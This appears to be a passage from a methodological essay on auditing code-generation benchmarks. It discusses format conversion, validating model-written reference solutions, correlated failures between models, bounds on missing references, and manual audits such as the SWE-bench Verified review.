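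Some disagreements between formats come from random sampling. If a model solves a problem half the time, two attempts will give different results half the time, even in the same format. Running the functional version twice shows how many disagreements to expect from sampling alone. With ten attempts per format, calculating the difference in solve rates for each problem and then averaging over problems is better than treating the attempts as 4,000 separate pairs. Separate pairs would overstate the evidence, because ten attempts at one problem provide less information about the benchmark than one attempt at each of ten problems.

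Both runs should use the same temperature, token limit and time limit, but their instructions can't be identical. For example, the LiveCodeBench prompts in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tell the model to call its function after defining it for stdio problems, and not to call it for functional ones. A functional prompt also tends to include argument names and types that the converted prompt lacks. Adding these to the stdio prompt isolates the effect of reading and printing text, while using the benchmark's own prompt measures the effect of the whole conversion, including any information lost. Both measurements are useful, but a paper should state which one it reports.

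### Finding the cause of the failures

In the example, the first problems to read are the 30 solved only as functions. For each, the evaluator can replace the stdio program's input-reading code with code known to work and rerun the program. If it now passes, it had misread its input. If it still fails, the evaluator can compare its output by value. A pass then means a printing error, and the remaining failures are mostly faulty algorithms. The 10 problems solved only through stdio deserve the same attention, since a lax comparator may have accepted wrong output for some of them.

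Repairing and rerunning programs is slow, but it is less subjective than reading the code and choosing a label. When two experts independently labelled runtime errors for Nogueira and colleagues, their agreement was about 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model that labelled the rest of the programs matched the experts' final labels 81% to 91% of the time, depending on the language. The labels also cover only runtime errors, so they miss the many programs that misread their input and give a wrong answer without crashing.

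Nogueira and colleagues also suggest giving models fixed input-handling code with each problem, which would make a useful third condition in the paired experiment. If this code raises the stdio score to the functional score, parsing explains the gap, but if the score barely changes, the gap has another cause.

### Testing references against other programs

References need a different set of checks:

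| Check on the references | What it finds | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare several programs on new inputs | Faulty references | Several solutions, an input generator and a validator per problem | Mistakes that all the programs share |
| Rescore with another model's references | Dependence on one model's mistakes | A few attempts per problem | Mistakes that both models make |
| Calculate bounds for missing references | How far selection could shift a score | A count | Where in the range the true score lies |
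| Audit a random sample by hand | Vague descriptions, unfair tests | Days of expert time | Rare faults |

A model-written reference has already passed the supplied tests, so only new inputs can expose its remaining faults. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, developed a procedure that suits this purpose, although they used it to look for gaps in the official tests on AtCoder:

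1. Collect several accepted human submissions for the problem. They used eight.
2. Generate new inputs, and discard any that break the rules in the problem statement. A validator, written from the statement alone, does the discarding.
3. Run all the submissions on each input and take the answer that they agree on.
4. Settle disputes with a brute-force program, which is slow but simple enough to trust.

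OpenAI's Codex, an AI agent that writes and runs code, produced the inputs for the main result. Of the 20,375 accepted submissions run on these inputs, 729 appeared to be wrong. For 125 of those, a vote among a larger group of accepted submissions contradicted the eight references, so the references were wrong. Another 15 differed only by floating-point rounding. The remaining 589, or 2.9% of the sample, were real errors that AtCoder's tests had missed.

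Of the 125 false alarms, 123 came from a single problem. One bad reference can cause many false alarms, so it helps to count faults by problem as well as by test. The 2.9% also shows that contest sites can accept incorrect submissions, which makes a single accepted submission a risky reference. Xie and colleagues would have kept 92.5% of their 589 findings with one reference and all of them with three. The validator may have mattered even more. When they extended the work to five coding agents, they excluded 1,094 submissions because every input that had broken them was invalid.

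If a reference is wrong on 1% of valid inputs, a test on 300 random valid inputs has a 95% chance of exposing the error. Rarer faults, such as one that affects only an empty list, require deliberately chosen inputs.

A disagreement can come from an unclear specification rather than a faulty program. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that repeated failures across independently written programs may reveal parts of a specification that are hard to interpret. In that case, the specification needs fixing rather than the reference.

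Human submissions are easy to find for contest problems. MBPP has one solution per problem, so someone would have to write more. AutoCodeBench's problems exist nowhere else, so there are no human submissions to collect from other sites.

### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Programs from other models can be used instead, but their agreement is weaker evidence of a correct answer when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two programs are each wrong on 10% of inputs. If they fail independently and give the same wrong answer in 10% of the cases where both fail, only about 0.1% of the answers they agree on are wrong. If instead each program fails on 60% of the inputs where the other fails, and they give the same wrong answer in 80% of those cases, about 5% of the agreed answers are wrong, which is still half the error rate of either program alone.

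In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested how often LLM-written programs fail together, using twelve models and 224 contest problems. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs of programs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. This rose to 72% on edge cases, where a reference most needs checking. Majority votes among three programs achieved only 43% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs' mistakes were independent, and only 27% when all three programs came from the same model, so asking one model for three solutions is a particularly poor way to check a reference.

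Accepted human submissions seem to be a better source of reference answers than votes among model-written programs. Xie and colleagues compared the two on 41 new Codeforces problems, using answers from three accepted human programs. The model vote went against the human answer on 15 of 1,795 inputs, and the human answer was right each time. Human programmers share mistakes too, however, and in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, programs that people had developed independently often failed on the same inputs.

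### Replacing the reference model

If only model-written references are available, evaluators should repeat the scoring with references from a different model family. For CURE, they would keep all the model-written tests and replace QwQ's programs with programs from, for example, a DeepSeek or OpenAI model. The comparison should cover only problems for which both models produced a reference. Otherwise, the set of problems will change along with the references.

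Switching from one reference to the other cannot change unit test accuracy by more than the share of tests on which they disagree. If they give different outputs for 300 of 10,000 tests, accuracy can change by at most 3 percentage points. Those 300 tests are also the ones to inspect. If a test's input is valid and has only one right answer, at least one reference must be wrong.

If Qwen models' scores fell relative to other models' scores, QwQ's reference answers had probably favoured Qwen models. Unchanged scores would be reassuring but not conclusive, because Kim and colleagues found that accurate models share errors even when they come from different companies.

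### Counting the missing references

The number of problems without a reference puts hard limits on the true score. If a share s of problems have a reference and accuracy on those is a, accuracy on the whole benchmark lies between

$$sa \quad\text{and}\quad sa + (1-s)$$

If accuracy is 75% on the 80% of problems that have a reference, overall accuracy is between 60% and 80%. It is 60% if every test for the remaining problems is wrong and 80% if every one is right. Problems usually lack a reference because they are hard, so accuracy on them is probably no better than 75%, and the realistic range for overall accuracy is 60% to 75%.

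The limits for an improvement are much wider. Suppose training raised accuracy from 40% to 75% on the same 80% of problems. The gain over the whole benchmark could be anywhere from 8 to 48 points, because accuracy on the other 20% could in principle have fallen from 100% to zero or risen from zero to 100%. If 95% of problems had a reference, the range would shrink to about 28 to 38 points.

*An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) removed generated tests for problems that had no trusted solution to check them against. It also excluded LiveCodeBench and xCodeEval from this analysis because they had no suitable Python solutions. These exclusions are reasonable as long as readers can find out how much was left out.

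### Tests without any trusted solution

*Consistency Meets Verification* (Taherkhani, DaghighFarsoodeh and colleagues, 2026) presents ConVerTest, a method that tries to validate tests when no trusted solution exists. Tests generated from a program tend to pass even when the program has bugs, a problem the paper calls "circularity of error", so ConVerTest works from the task description instead. A model writes outlines of tests without expected outputs, completes each outline several times, and keeps the most common version. Separately, it writes several programs and revises each one after answering questions about that program's possible flaws.

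Every program then runs on every test. Programs that pass exactly the same tests form a group, and each group gets the score

$$\text{tests passed} \times \sqrt{\text{programs in the group}}$$

A group of four programs that pass the same 8 tests scores 16, while a single program that passes 10 tests scores 10. One program from the higher-scoring group becomes the reference, and the method discards the tests that program fails. On two sets of Python problems, this improved the share of valid tests by up to 39% over the baselines. The starting point was low, as only 35% to 51% of the tests that one of Google's Gemma models wrote for BigCodeBench were valid.

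The weakness, as with CURE's training reward, is that a shared misunderstanding can lead the method to keep wrong tests and discard correct ones. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) warns that self-generated tests may miss the same errors as the model that generated them, and uses official verdicts to audit them. A benchmark builder could similarly check the method by first trying it on problems with trusted solutions and publishing the error rate. Even high code coverage shows only which code a test ran, not whether the test checked the result properly (Leary, Hanuska and Brown, *TestMap*, 2026).

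### Audits by hand

Comparing programs won't reveal a test that enforces a rule missing from the description if all the programs happen to follow that rule. Somebody has to read the problem. If a share r of items are faulty, a random sample of n items contains no faulty ones with probability

$$(1-r)^n$$

If about 3% of a benchmark's items are faulty, a random sample of 100 has a 5% chance of containing no faulty items. Finding no faults in such a sample is therefore still compatible with a fault rate of about 3%. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is 3/n for n items checked, so lowering it to 1% takes 300 items with no faults found. These limits assume that reviewers catch every fault. If they catch only 70%, finding no faults in 100 items is compatible with a rate of about 4%.

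Xie and colleagues checked 203 of their findings by hand and overturned none. Using a slightly more cautious formula, they put the upper limit on the share of false findings at 1.87%. The larger inspection of Multi-LCB tasks can't be used to set a similar limit for damaged tests, because its reported result covers only language-specific features.

A much more thorough audit shows what careful reading can find. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks in which a model has to fix a real issue in a Python project. Three experts had reviewed each task before its release in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported a new audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked every issue they raised. They found serious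 flaws in 59.4%:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests that insist on particular implementation details | 35.5% |
| Tests for behaviour that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

In one task from the code-checking tool Pylint, the tests import a function, `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that gives the function another name crashes before the tests start. In a task from the maths library SymPy, the original code change fixed three issues. The description covers one of them, but the tests cover all three.

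OpenAI audited tasks that its model often failed, so the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed tasks make up at least 16% of the 500. Auditing failures is an efficient way to find tests that reject correct solutions, but it can't find tests that accept wrong ones. Estimating a fault rate requires a random sample, and it is worth doing both kinds of audit.

A model can pass an unfair task because it has seen the answer, so a pass doesn't establish that the task is fair, although people often assume it does. In OpenAI's audit, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the project's release notes.

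### How often benchmark builders run such checks

The survey by Cao and colleagues suggests that most builders who check their data do it by reading. It found manual checks in 45.8% of code benchmarks and checks that involve running code in only 1.2%. The second figure is surprisingly low for a field whose data consists of programs, but it is probably an underestimate. The annotators counted a check only if the benchmark's paper described it, and some builders must have run their reference solutions without mentioning it. The number of new benchmarks with manual checks rose from 84 in 2024 to 193 in 2025.

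Other common practices make it hard for outsiders to check a benchmark themselves. About two thirds of the evaluations ran only once, 38% of the benchmarks don't disclose their prompts, and only about one in six publishes its logged results. Without stored outputs, outsiders can't regrade them with a different comparator, and without prompts they can't tell whether a model had enough information to read its input. Cost is only one reason for these practices. In Cao and colleagues' survey of 49 researchers, more than 40% thought it unimportant to record the hardware and software used in an experiment.

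### What a paper should report

A paper that converts problems or uses model-written references should give readers:

- the full conversion rule, including nested lists, empty values and strings with spaces, and the exact prompts
- how many inputs decoded correctly, and how many known solutions passed in each format
- how the comparator works, and the score under both text and value comparison
- for at least one model, how many problems it solved in both formats, in only one, and in neither
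- where each reference came from, and how many problems have none
- the main results with a second set of references
- how many items people checked by hand, how they chose them, and what they found
- the generated programs and their outputs, so that others can grade them again
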